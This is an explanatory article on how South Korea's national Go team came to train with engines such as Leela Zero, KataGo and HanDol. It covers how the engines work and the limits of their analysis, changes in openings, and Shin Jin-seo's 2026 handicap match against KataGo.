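# How South Korea's national Go team trained with AI programs after AlphaGo

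## What Go engines show a player

Go, which Koreans call baduk, is a board game for two players. The Korea Baduk Association selects and coaches a national team of professionals. In March 2016, the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the country's most famous players, in a match in Seoul. From late 2017, other programmers released programs of the same type for anyone to use, and the national team came to train with them. These programs, called engines, play Go and evaluate positions. The team's engines have included Leela Zero, KataGo and the Korean company NHN's HanDol.

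### Rules, komi and ranks

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with Black going first. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The aim is to gain territory, the empty points a player has surrounded. When neither player sees anything left to gain, both pass and count the score. The Chinese method gives one point for every intersection a player occupies or surrounds. Korean and Japanese players count territory and captured stones, and the two methods usually agree to within a point.

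In an even game, Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points, called komi, commonly 6.5 or 7.5. The half point rules out a draw. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones on the board. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz in an August 2026 interview that two handicap stones, with White's komi cut to half a point, are worth about 18 points. Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, had that handicap when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026.

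Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and each rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with far smaller steps. A 9 dan professional is generally no more than two or three stones stronger than a 1 dan, so a professional who wants to improve is looking for mistakes of a few points.

### AlphaGo in 2016 and 2017

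DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, built AlphaGo, which beat Lee four games to one. In January 2017 a stronger version, playing online as Master, won all 60 of its games against leading professionals, and in May it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world number one. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, offered players 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself and promised a teaching tool. The tool appeared that December, with win rates for some 6,000 openings. This material was worth studying, but it was fixed. Kim (2026), in the ZDNet Korea article *신진서가 꺾은 바둑 AI '카타고'…알파고와 무엇이 다른가*, points out that DeepMind never released AlphaGo's code or its trained model. Professionals therefore could not load their own games into AlphaGo and try different moves.

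### How an engine arrives at its figures

DeepMind published the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017). The paper describes AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned from the rules alone. The engines that players use today follow its three-part design.

The core of a Go engine is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters are adjusted during training. It takes the board and the last few moves as input, and outputs a probability, *p*, for every possible move and an estimate, *v*, of how likely the player to move is to win.

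A tree search then checks these first guesses by looking ahead. For each move it keeps the network's probability *P*, the number of visits *N* (how often the search has examined the move) and the average evaluation *Q* of the positions that followed. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *U*, where *U* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*).

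The search visits a move more often if the move has turned out well so far, or if the network rates it highly and the search has barely tried it. When the program reaches a position that is new to the tree, it runs the network once, adds the result to the averages for the moves that led there, and returns to the starting position. After many rounds, most of the visits have gone to the moves that still look good, and AlphaGo Zero chose its move by visit count. Search made the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 Elo and the network with search at 5,185, and a gap of just 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four.

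The last part is training by self-play. The network starts with random parameters, and the program plays against itself, using the search to choose moves. For each position it stores the search's distribution of visits, π, and the eventual winner, *z*. It then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term grows when the network predicts the result poorly, and the second grows when its proposed moves differ from those the search selected. The third keeps the parameters θ small. A better network makes the search stronger, the stronger search produces better games, and the cycle repeats. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

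DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. This is perhaps the paper's most interesting result for a student of the game, because it means an engine of this type can recommend moves that no teacher has ever taught. The training loop produces only probabilities and evaluations, and it neither uses nor generates reasons for moves.

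### Leela Zero and KataGo

The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The Leela Zero documentation describes it as essentially an open-source version of that program. But DeepMind had not released the trained parameters, and recomputing them on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years. Pascutto therefore divided the work among volunteers, who ran the program on their own computers and uploaded the self-play games to a central server. A companion program, Lizzie, showed the search on a board as it ran and graphed the win rate, which is the engine's estimate, in percent, of a side's chance of winning. Players could now examine their own games move by move.

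David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo on 27 February 2019. A game of more than 200 moves gives a network in training only one result to learn from, a win or a loss. If the network lost because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't identify that corner. To address this, Wu had the network also predict which side would own each point of the board at the end and the final difference in score (Wu 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Errors in the ownership forecast show which region the network misread. When Wu removed these two targets in trial runs of about two days, training took roughly 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, the largest effect of the six techniques he tested this way. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's engine, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

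So the features that players now value most began partly as a way to save computing time. Wu did have players in mind for another change. Earlier engines of this type aimed only to win, by any margin. With a big lead they gave points away, and when far behind, with every move close to a certain loss, they lost all direction. KataGo's search adds a bonus for points to the value of winning:

*u* = ±1 + *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*).

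Here *x* is the final margin, *x*₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search, *b* is the width of the board, and *c* is a weight, which Wu set at 0.4 for most of the main training run. With these settings on a full-size board, one point near the expected score is worth about two thirds of a percentage point of win rate. The arctangent flattens out for large margins, so the search gains little from a risky attempt to gain fifty points. Wu also included handicap games, unusual komi values and positions with serious mistakes in the training, because human games contain situations that two strong engines would never reach.

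### Reading an analysis screen

Suppose a professional is reviewing a game she played as Black. She stops at move 63 and lets the engine run for 10,000 visits. All the figures below are invented and given from Black's perspective.

| Move | Win rate | Score lead | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the engine's first choice | 54.0% | +0.8 | 8,600 |
| B, the second candidate | 52.8% | +0.5 | 1,390 |
| C, the move she played | 41.5% | −1.9 | 3 |
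| C, after a search of its own | 44.6% | −1.2 | 10,000 |

The software marks A with a blue spot. The score lead is the engine's estimate of how many points ahead a side will finish, so after A, Black should win by a little under a point. B is only 0.3 points worse, which is too small a difference to worry about.

Her own move, C, has only three visits, so its figures in the third row are close to a guess. Engines often give a player's move this few visits. With the constants in Wu's paper, a move that the network gives one chance in a thousand will typically get its first visit only after the search has made more than 30,000 visits to other moves. A contributor to *On using Lizzie + LZ/KataGo/minigo etc*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, described the same problem in published engine commentaries, where the move from the game sometimes had no visits. The contributor distrusted estimates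 from fewer than 10,000 visits but admitted that players had no agreed threshold.

To compare the moves fairly, she can play C on the board and let the engine search from there, which gives the last row. C lowered her win rate by 9.4 percentage points and her expected score by 2.0 points. With KataGo she can also call up the ownership map to see where she lost the two points. She might find, for example, that a group in the lower right has gone from safely Black to doubtful.

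Win rate and score lead register mistakes very differently. If Black is winning by 25 points, a two-point mistake might move the win rate from 99.6 to 99.4 percent, a change nobody would notice on a graph. The KataGo documentation gives handicap games as the typical case: Black's win rate stays near 100 percent through one large mistake after another, until suddenly the game is close. The score lead falls with each mistake by the number of points lost. Players also already count points during their own games, so the unit is familiar. Morse thinks this is why KataGo was immediately more useful for study than any earlier engine.

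Win rate is still useful because losing two points in a close game can decide it, which the score lead alone does not show. In another Life in 19x19 thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a poster using Morse's screen name, TelegraphGo, argued that percentages are the right measure of which position is easier for an engine to win against another engine. That is a different question from which position is easier for a human to win against another human.

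### Limits of the advice

When a player wants to know why one move is better than another, the engine shows her a sequence of moves and a number evaluating the result. She can try her own replies and see how the engine refutes them, which often settles tactical questions. Questions of judgment are harder. Morse calls the engine's evaluation a "black box" that takes the whole board as input and outputs an assessment. In his opinion, Shin Jin-seo read out sequences at least as well as KataGo in their 2026 match, but KataGo was far better at judging which of several promising outcomes was worth most. If he is right, engines surpass professionals most in judgment, which they don't explain, so the player or her coach has to work out the reasons.

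The figures are also forecasts that assume the engine's preferred moves will follow. Move A may be worth 0.8 points only if Black finds a difficult reply fifteen moves later. A player who copies A without knowing that reply can easily do worse than with B. The score lead is an average, so it doesn't show how widely the possible results vary. A lead of +0.8 can describe a quiet position that will end within a few points either way, or a fight that one side will win by thirty.

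Go engines fail in some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues trained programs that beat KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses. Players had known well before then that engines could make mistakes in very large fights and in unusual shapes. Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, combines the two, and many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Huge groups race to capture each other with no margin for error, and an early choice can take effect a hundred moves later. In 2019, engines including KataGo missed many of the key moves.

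Wu described in a post for Jane Street how he trained KataGo on the problem for a week. About 70 percent of the self-play games began from positions in the problem, many of them taken from earlier human analysis, and the rest were ordinary games. He gave the program no information about which moves people thought best. KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days, and it also found new ones. The best human line had ended with Black winning by three points, but with KataGo's improvements White appeared to win by one or two.

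Even then some errors remained. In a few lines KataGo's estimate was far from the value Wu found by playing the line out, and in others the search needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move. Ordinary professional games rarely contain positions this extreme, but they do contain big fights, where a blue spot that appears after a few seconds needs a much longer search before anyone learns from it.

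## How the national team came to train with engines

### The team and its coaches

The Korea Baduk Association (Hankuk Kiwon) formed a standing national squad in 2014 under the former world champion Yoo Chang-hyuk. Its members are professionals who spend most of the year competing against one another, individually in tournaments and for clubs in the Korean league. They also study together and prepare for international events such as the Asian Games and the Nongshim Cup, an annual team contest between Korea, China and Japan.

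Before engines, professionals learned from books, old game records and group discussion, including reviews straight after a match. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) note in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that players generally could not analyse their moves numerically. Two players who disagreed about an opening move could argue from experience but had no independent way to settle the question.

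Mok Jin-seok became head coach in 2016, the year AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so the team's shift to training with AI happened while he was in charge. In an Arirang News interview quoted in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*, Mok said that today's players have to accept AI "and make it their own". He thought Shin Jin-seo absorbed its moves better than other professionals did. He did not describe the team's daily training in those remarks.

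Hong Min-pyo later took over. A Sookmyung Women's University course outline lists him as the national team's head coach, and the Asia Business Daily's *Yoo In-chon Encourages Shin Jin-seo 9-dan* reports that he met the culture minister as Shin's coach in February 2024.

### Dating the engines

In a 2019 interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin said he had been using an engine since 2017. A reasonable guess is that he started with Pascutto's older program Leela, which gained an AlphaGo-style network in February 2017, or with Leela Zero, which followed that October. It can't have been KataGo, because Wu released it in 2019.

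The best evidence of Leela Zero's use comes from the autumn of 2018. A British amateur who posts as Uberdude visited the association's building in Seoul for a Korean league match and described the evening on the Life in 19x19 forum (Uberdude, in *Korean baduk league visit*). In a room next to the television studio, professionals were following the games with Leela Zero on the Lizzie display. They belonged to a league club and its circle of friends, so this was not a national team session, but Shin was the club's first board. Choi and colleagues do say that the association and the national team use Leela Zero for training, but their October 2023 paper gives no starting date. KataGo had long been the stronger program by then, so the team probably began using Leela Zero years earlier.

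In December 2021, a culture ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that the players going to the Hangzhou Asian Games were "already training using AI" (*Go Rank and Grade System Standardized... Skill Measurement Using AI*). The official didn't name an engine.

It is harder to tell when the team adopted KataGo than when it adopted the other programs. By February 2026, South Korean professionals used KataGo more than any other program, according to Michelle Kim's MIT Technology Review feature *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026). The website Live in the Future quotes Shin as saying that KataGo became much stronger around 2020. The team may have switched to it then, but this is an inference from the program's improvement, and the switch could have come at any time after KataGo's release.

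### HanDol

AlphaGo inspired the games company NHN to build its own Go engine, HanDol, which the company tested in public. Between December 2018 and January 2019, HanDol played five of South Korea's leading professionals (Shin Min-jun, Lee Dong-hoon, Kim Ji-seok, Park Jung-hwan and Shin Jin-seo) and beat them all.

Shin Jin-seo, then 18, was the fifth to lose to HanDol. "There was a big difference in judgment," he said afterwards, according to Aju News. He could enjoy waiting for a human opponent to make a mistake and finding it, but HanDol made almost none, which frustrated him. He thought professionals of his generation would struggle to win even if they worked hard. Seven years later, Morse also attributed KataGo's advantage to judgment.

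NHN rated HanDol, Korea's best-known Go engine, above the 2016 version of AlphaGo and below AlphaGo Zero. In August 2019 HanDol came third in a world tournament for Go programs, behind two Chinese engines, as Lee Jin-gyu recounts in *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'* (2020).

That December Lee Sedol chose HanDol as the opponent for his retirement match. The first game, on 18 December, was a handicap game. Lee took two stones but still gave White 7.5 points of komi, as Yeo Dong-eun of My Daily reported. Morse estimated that the full komi cut the value of the two stones from about 18 points to about 11. Lee won in 92 moves after HanDol misread a ladder, a diagonal chase that beginners learn to follow. He described the mistake as close to a bug. Because he won, he played the second game, the next day, without a handicap, and lost. For the third, on 21 December in his home county of Sinan,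 he went back to two stones and lost again, so HanDol won the match 2–1.

It is unclear whether NHN also supplied HanDol to the national team, and the team's use of HanDol is much less certain than its use of Leela Zero. Choi and colleagues list HanDol with Leela Zero and KataGo among the engines that professionals have learned from, but they mention only Leela Zero in connection with the national team. NHN announced its part in the Lee match in detail, and Yeo's preview describes the company as a host and organiser that provided the program. No comparable announcement about the national team has turned up, nor has a date or any terms.

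### From preparation to review

Most accounts of the training come from individual players and from Uberdude, who spent an evening at the league. They show how Korean professionals, including the team's best player, study, but they don't include a training schedule from the coaches.

Players begin working with engines before the game, by studying the opening. Shin said in the 2019 interview that he used an engine to predict what his opponents would play early in the game. According to Choi and colleagues, the engine shows several good moves with their win rates, the player picks one, and the engine then shows the best replies. By repeating this, a player can explore the variations an opponent is likely to choose. Players also study openings together. Before the league match in 2018, Uberdude saw Shin leading a discussion of josekis (established sequences of moves in a corner, traditionally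 judged fair to both sides) that had come from engines.

Professional events forbid players from using engines during a game, but their teammates can use one elsewhere. One professional in the side room had a laptop on which Leela Zero reached about 70,000 playouts (a measure close to visits) in a reasonable time, so Uberdude assumed that it was running on a more powerful computer somewhere else. A contributor to the same forum wanted only 10,000 visits before trusting an estimate. In one game, Leela Zero estimated that the club's player, Kim Myeong-hoon, had a 2 percent chance of winning. He recovered a little, and then his opponent made a solid connection that looked safe. The win rate swung by 30 percentage points, to muted squeals in the room, and Kim went on to win.

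The next step is review, which can confirm a player's decisions as well as correct them. Shin won his game that evening, but he had been behind at several points, and Leela Zero had rated a sacrifice of two stones unfavorably. While he was still playing, a colleague explored how the game might have gone without the sacrifice. Afterwards Shin went through the game with Lizzie. In one position he had expected his opponent to press directly against his stones, but the engine rated a looser move one space away higher. In another he had ignored a threat in order to defend elsewhere, and the engine's choice matched his.

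Shin studies the same way on his own. He told Michelle Kim that every morning he opens KataGo, looks at the blue spot marking its choice, and rearranges the stones to try to understand it. Before a match this takes up most of his waking hours, and he compared it to an ascetic practice. ABC 17 News reported that he spends more than 70 percent of his training time with KataGo. Kim Chae-young, one of the leading women professionals, told Michelle Kim that she is less concerned with reasoning through each move than with developing a feeling for it, and that she first had to abandon what she had learned before. Both players say they still cannot understand some of the engine's moves.

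The professionals still discuss games as a group, as they did before AI, but they now use the engine to settle questions. Uberdude had the impression that they trusted Leela Zero's evaluation of who was ahead more than their own. He doesn't speak Korean and was judging by their clicks and body language, so his account is weak evidence of what they believed, but it is better evidence that they consulted the engine from the opening to the end of the game. Lee Chang-ho, a Korean champion of an earlier generation, also looked at the screen with the others, but he spent part of the evening replaying a game alone on a board. According to Yeo, he joked to reporters in December 2019 that he was so bad at studying with AI that the gap kept growing.

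Players who study with an engine also depend less on training in person with others. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that women had struggled to enter the male circles where the best matches took place, and that engines had given them much better training conditions. Top male players had seemed invincible to Kim Chae-young until she analysed their games with KataGo and saw how often they made mistakes.

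The evidence is weakest for practice games against the engine. Morse told Lantz that many professionals play them against KataGo, but he was not talking about the Korean team. Lee Chang-ho mentioned a game he happened to play against an AI, which he lost by about 50 points. Shin's 2019 game with HanDol was a public match, so it doesn't show that anyone played such games routinely. Analysis has a practical advantage, since a professional will almost certainly lose an even game against an engine, while a review lets her stop at the move where the game started to go wrong.

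### Korea's results

The Nongshim Cup results look at first like good evidence that the training worked. Each country enters five players. The winner of each game stays on to face the next opponent and the loser is out, according to Kim Ri-won's 2026 profile of Shin, *나마저 지면 끝이다* ("If I lose too, it's over"). China won the cup four times in a row up to February 2017. Korea won in early 2018, China won the next two, and Korea then won every cup from 2021 to 2024.

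Korea's results match the engines' release dates only loosely. Its win in 2018 came a few months after the first release of Leela Zero, which left little time for study to take effect. Korea then lost twice in the period when its professionals certainly had the program. The training could still have helped if players needed a few years to absorb the new moves, or if the real change came with a stronger KataGo around 2020. In the remark that Live in the Future quotes, Shin pointed out that KataGo's improvement coincided with his rise to world number one. But he also turned 20 that year, and a gifted player may well improve at that age anyway.

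A bigger problem with crediting engines for Korea's lead is that Chinese players had them too. Earlier in 2018, Uberdude had watched Chinese professionals in Cambridge follow games with the same Leela Zero and Lizzie that he later saw in Seoul. KataGo is free to download anywhere. China also had Jueyi, the engine of the technology company Tencent, and two Chinese programs had finished ahead of HanDol. Equally good advice can make both sides stronger without changing which one wins. Engines could explain the lead only if Korean players learned more from them than Chinese players did.

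Mok believed that one Korean player did. According to Go Magic, Shin had won 16 Nongshim games in a row by February 2024, breaking the record Lee Chang-ho set in 2005. He won five in the 2021 cup, four in 2022, one in 2023 and six in 2024. In the 2024 run, after his four teammates had been eliminated, he beat all five Chinese players and the last Japanese player. Their elimination is evidence against any claim that training had lifted the whole squad above its rivals.

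The format has always allowed one player to win the cup for a whole team. *The "Baduk Three Kingdoms" That Made Park Bogum Smile* (Ryu Jeong-min, 2022) describes Lee Chang-ho in Shanghai in February 2005, the only Korean left against a crowd of cheerful Chinese opponents. He won the cup for Korea more than ten years before any professional could train with a strong engine.

The Asian Games are a fairer test of the squad, because several players compete at once in the team event and one of them can't win a round alone. At Hangzhou in 2023, the Korean men, who had been training with AI, won the team gold by beating China 4–1 in the final. This is probably the best evidence that the whole team benefited. But Korea had also won the men's team gold in 2010, the previous time the Games included Go, when programs played only at amateur level. And Hsu Hao-hung of Taiwan won the men's individual event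 at Hangzhou.

Data on how many hours each player spent with an engine would help separate the effect of training from that of talent, but Choi and colleagues looked for such data and could not get it. They did find that professionals' moves improved after strong engines became public, so Korea's players probably improved too. It is much harder to argue that the national team's programme put them ahead of China. Michelle Kim reports that competing professionally without AI is now essentially impossible. If so, a Korean team that refused to use engines would have fallen behind, and the training may have been necessary for Korea's winning run even though most of the wins were Shin's.

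## Changes in openings and in Shin Jin-seo's play

### The early 3-3 invasion

Engines changed the opening more than any other part of the game. One example is the 3-3 invasion, a move that teachers used to warn their students against. A stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each of two edges, develops quickly towards the sides and the centre but leaves the corner underneath it open. The opponent can take that corner by playing at the 3-3 point, diagonally below the stone.

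In this example, Black has a stone on the 4-4 point in the lower left corner. Coordinates in the table give the line from the left edge first, then the line from the bottom.

| Move | Point | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, White | 3-3 | Enters the corner |
| 2, Black | 4-3 | Blocks White along the bottom |
| 3, White | 3-4 | Makes room along the left side |
| 4, Black | 4-5 | Keeps White from turning out towards the centre |
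| 5, White | 4-2 | Slips underneath Black's blocking stone |
| 6, Black | 5-2 | Stops White from going further |
| 7, White | 3-2 | Connects the stone at 4-2 to the corner |
| 8, Black | 5-3 | Closes a gap where White could cut |

Textbooks gave all eight moves, and White usually added another on the left side. This left White with roughly ten points in the corner, and Black with the next turn and a solid wall facing the rest of the board. Early in the game that area is nearly empty, so a wall can help with almost anything Black does later. Teachers thought ten points was too little in return. Invading a corner early was a bad trade, as Michelle Kim summarises the old principle, and students learned to wait until the wall would be less useful.

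Engines invade early but tend to stop after move 4, or after one more push up the left side, and then play elsewhere. Players, explaining this after the fact, say that moves 5 to 8 gain White a little territory but also repair Black's wall. If White leaves them out, the wall has no firm base on the bottom edge, and White can use the next turn to make it less valuable. Black can later threaten the corner by playing at 4-2, but that uses up a turn.

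AlphaGo's 2017 games made the early invasion popular, and professionals now play it within the first dozen or so moves. They still use the exchange at the bottom, but they save it for the right moment.

Morse drew a broader lesson from such cases in the interview with Lantz. Players used to treat a joseki as a unit and finish it, but they learned from engines that the situation elsewhere on the board may justify leaving it at any point. A player can also start several standard patterns at once and switch between them, so that the opponent's replies add up to a bad result even though each would be correct alone.

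### Have openings become the same?

Many professionals think AI training has made openings less varied. Players told Michelle Kim that the first 50 moves of a game often match an engine's suggestions. Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean commentator, said that moves once considered common sense have disappeared. By this account, everyone now memorises much the same efficient opening, which has narrowed the gap between players, and the contest starts in the middle game, which has too many possible positions to memorise.

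Ke Jie told a Chinese news outlet in 2021 that he, like the fans, found it tiring and painful to watch the same openings again and again. Lee Sedol told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." He used to inspire fans by finding new ways to play, and he said this reason for playing had vanished.

Lee Sedol was more positive about engines in *8 years later* (2024), an article for Google's blog, where he wrote that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. Google is not a neutral publisher of opinions about AlphaGo, but this remark is compatible with his other one, because players can find many new moves with an engine and then all play the same ones.

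Morse disagrees with the complaint. He thinks top professionals now rely less on long memorised sequences than they did before AI, and more on general principles of how an engine approaches the opening. He also thinks what they still learn from engines mostly makes them more creative. But he admitted to Lantz that he doesn't know well how top professionals study. Nam Chi-hyung, the Go professor, told Michelle Kim almost the opposite about principles, saying that leading players can imitate the moves but have not worked out the general ideas behind them. If she is right, they have little choice but to memorise.

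Shin responds to the complaint by saying he can still play Go that tells "a story that only a human can." His claim is easier to defend for the middle game than for the opening, because once players leave their prepared moves, they have to rely on their own judgment, and fans get the mistakes and comebacks they enjoy. Park said that games between engines are too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting. But Lee was known for inventing provocative openings, and human play in the middle game doesn't restore the part of the game he misses.

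### "Shintelligence"

Korean fans call Shin *Shin-gong-jineung*, a pun on his surname and *in-gong-jineung*, the Korean for artificial intelligence. English writers translate it as "Shintelligence". The evidence usually given for the nickname is a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, which Michelle Kim cites. In that study, 37.5 percent of Shin's moves matched the engine's first choice, compared with an average of 28.5 percent for all the players.

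In a game of 220 moves, each side plays 110. Shin would match the engine on about 41 of his moves, compared with about 31 for the average player. His nickname is therefore based on a difference of roughly ten moves a game, and he would still play a different move from the engine's about 69 times.

Michelle Kim's article doesn't name the engine or give the number of visits, and the league's original report, which might explain the method, has not been found. Both details matter because an engine's first choice can change as the search continues, and a newer network may prefer a different move. Kim also cites a 2023 study in which top players as a group matched AI on more than a third of their moves. That would put Shin much closer to his rivals, but the two studies may have used different counting methods.

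Even if the method were known, a match rate would be an imperfect measure of how much someone plays like an engine, because many moves in Go are forced. If an opponent threatens to capture ten stones and only one move saves them, an engine, a professional and most amateurs will all play it. A player whose games contain many direct threats will therefore match the engine more often than one who plays quiet games.

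Near-equal moves cause the opposite problem. Move B in the invented analysis screen earlier was only 0.3 points worse than the blue spot, but it would count as a miss, just like a blunder that loses 20 points. Two players with the same match rate could differ greatly in strength if one's misses were tiny and the other's were serious.

Memorising ten more engine moves per opening than the average professional would also be enough to produce the whole gap, even if Shin played the rest of the game like everyone else.

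The average also makes it doubtful that the first 50 moves are identical to the engine's choices, which is the strongest version of the claim about openings. If they were, each player would match the engine 25 times in the opening. The average player matches it only about 31 times in the whole game, which would leave six matches in the remaining 85 moves. That is implausibly few, since forced moves alone should produce more. Unless the league left out the opening or counted in some other unusual way, players must depart from the engine's first choice fairly often even in the first 50 moves. They may well be choosing among a handful of moves that the engine rates almost equally, which would still look repetitive to Ke Jie.

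Morse told Lantz that when Shin commented on his own world championship games for Baduk TV, he sometimes pointed out a KataGo recommendation that he considered an error and gave the move he thought was correct.

### Shin before and after KataGo

Shin told Michelle Kim that his game "has changed a lot" because he has to follow the directions AI suggests to some extent. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying that everyone studied with KataGo but that it played a massive role in his reaching the top.

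Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, an article about Shin's memoir, describes how as a boy he played thousands of games on internet servers with 10 or 30 seconds a move. His style then was fast, instinctive and chaotic. He is now known for controlled play, a change that is consistent with years of checking moves against an engine.

Shin was a strong player before KataGo was released. He turned professional in 2012 and reached the semi-final of the LG Cup, a major international tournament, in 2016, before he had any modern engine to study with. Go Magic recounts that he overslept, rushed to the board and blundered away a winning position with more than an hour left on his clock. He also lost ten games in a row to one rival. By the time he played HanDol, shortly before KataGo's release, he was one of the country's leading professionals.

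The dates only partly fit the KataGo explanation. Shin won his first major world title in February 2020, around the time he says KataGo became much stronger. But according to Go Magic, he has been first on the website Go Ratings since 2019, when KataGo was new. KataGo may have extended a lead he was already building, and the engines he used before it may also have helped him improve.

Some of what Shin needed to improve had little to do with finding better moves. His 2016 blunder came from impatience in a position he already knew how to win. An engine could show him afterwards how much the mistake had hurt his position, but he had to learn for himself to slow down. He can still be beaten. In the LG Cup that ended in June 2026, Wang Xinghao of China beat him in the semi-final and went on to win the title (Star News Korea, 2026).

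### The match against KataGo in July 2026

The Korea Baduk Association first approached Google DeepMind about a match between Shin and AlphaGo for the tenth anniversary of Lee's defeat. Shin told Michelle Kim that he thought he could win by targeting AlphaGo's weaknesses. He played KataGo instead, in the Korea Economic Daily's television studio in Seoul. The newspaper and a publisher of mathematics workbooks sponsored the match.

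Shin received two handicap stones and gave only half a point of komi, so he started every game about 18.5 points ahead. He had five hours of thinking time per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds and, according to the Yangcheng Evening News (2026) in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, could not calculate during Shin's turns.

| Game | Date | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
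| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 moves |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 moves |

KataGo began the first game with a strange approach to one of Shin's corner stones, from three spaces away. Morse said Shin took this to mean that the engine was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best moves. Shin defended too much, fell behind, and then attacked too hard to make up for it. He started a fight in the centre and lost it. Lee Bok-jin (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, reported Shin's resignation as another human failure to beat AI.

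Shin had come hoping to win all three games. He later told reporters that after the first game, he thought even one win would be hard.

### How a long joseki protected the lead

In the second game he used a plan he had prepared for more than a month, according to Jung Myung-jin's *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (2026). In the lower right corner he played the "flying knife", one of the longest and most complicated josekis in modern Go. The Chinese call it Mi's flying knife, after the professional Mi Yuting.

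The moves are complicated, but the fair result of a joseki preserves any existing lead. If Black is 18 points ahead beforehand, Black is still 18 points ahead afterwards, with much less of the board open. KataGo can catch up only where Shin still has decisions to make, and he loses nothing on the moves he knows by heart.

By a rough calculation, knowing the joseki kept Shin from losing about three more points, which is most of his winning margin. His lead fell by 14 points, from 18.5 to 4.5, over about 145 moves of his own. If the joseki took 50 moves, 25 of them his, and he played those perfectly, he lost the 14 points over his other 120 moves, or about 0.12 points per move. The estimate assumes he would have lost points at the same rate if he had had to find the 25 joseki moves himself. The rate would probably have been higher, because the opening was complicated.

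A strong human giving two stones would have seen the danger and left the joseki early, even if that meant playing a slightly weaker move, to reach a position Shin had not studied. KataGo could not make that judgement because it has no information about what its opponent has memorised. Morse pointed out that Shin had learned the answers from KataGo.

The rest of the game was much less comfortable. KataGo attacked in the middle game and Shin thought for a while that he was losing. He calmed down, found the right move and played the endgame accurately. The game took about four hours and 50 minutes. Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called it the first win by any professional against KataGo in an official game. (Cheon counted 290 moves and the Yangcheng Evening News 299.)

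In the third game KataGo opened differently, and Shin answered solidly. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (Hong Kong Economic Journal, 2026) described a calm contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle game. In Morse's view, Shin deliberately gave up a point here and there to simplify the position and never came close to losing his lead. He received 250 million won, including his playing fee, and a Genesis car.

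Edaily (2026) took its headline from Shin's comment after the match: *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"*, or "I played my own baduk rather than imitating AI." He told the Korea Economic Daily that copying AI moves had led to heavy fighting and frequent, easy losses. He was probably including practice games, since he lost only once in the match. In the second game he still relied on a sequence he had studied with the engine, so Live in the Future overstates the change when it concludes that he won by abandoning the approach that had made him famous. He did give up KataGo's way of playing when it is behind or level, which is to accept complications and rely on its judgment to handle them. A human with an 18-point lead has no reason to play that way, because he is already ahead and can't judge complications as well as KataGo.

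### What the result says about the gap

Live in the Future quotes Shin as saying that it is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, explains that the organisers chose the handicap stones and extra time to make the chances roughly equal. Some coverage left out the handicap, as in PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

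The Hong Kong Economic Journal put Shin's win rate at the start of the third game, when he had a two-stone handicap, at 99 percent. He had lost the first game with the same handicap. The 99 percent figure assumes that both players are as strong as an engine, and people do far worse. According to Morse, Tencent's engine Jueyi wins about 90 percent of its casual games against professionals who receive two stones, though the players have only a minute a move.

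Shin's result was therefore very good. If he had a 10 percent chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three less than 3 percent of the time. With a 30 percent chance he would do it about 22 percent of the time, and with an even chance, half the time. His result suggests that he does better than the typical professional against Jueyi, but three games are too few to show whether he is the favourite with two stones.

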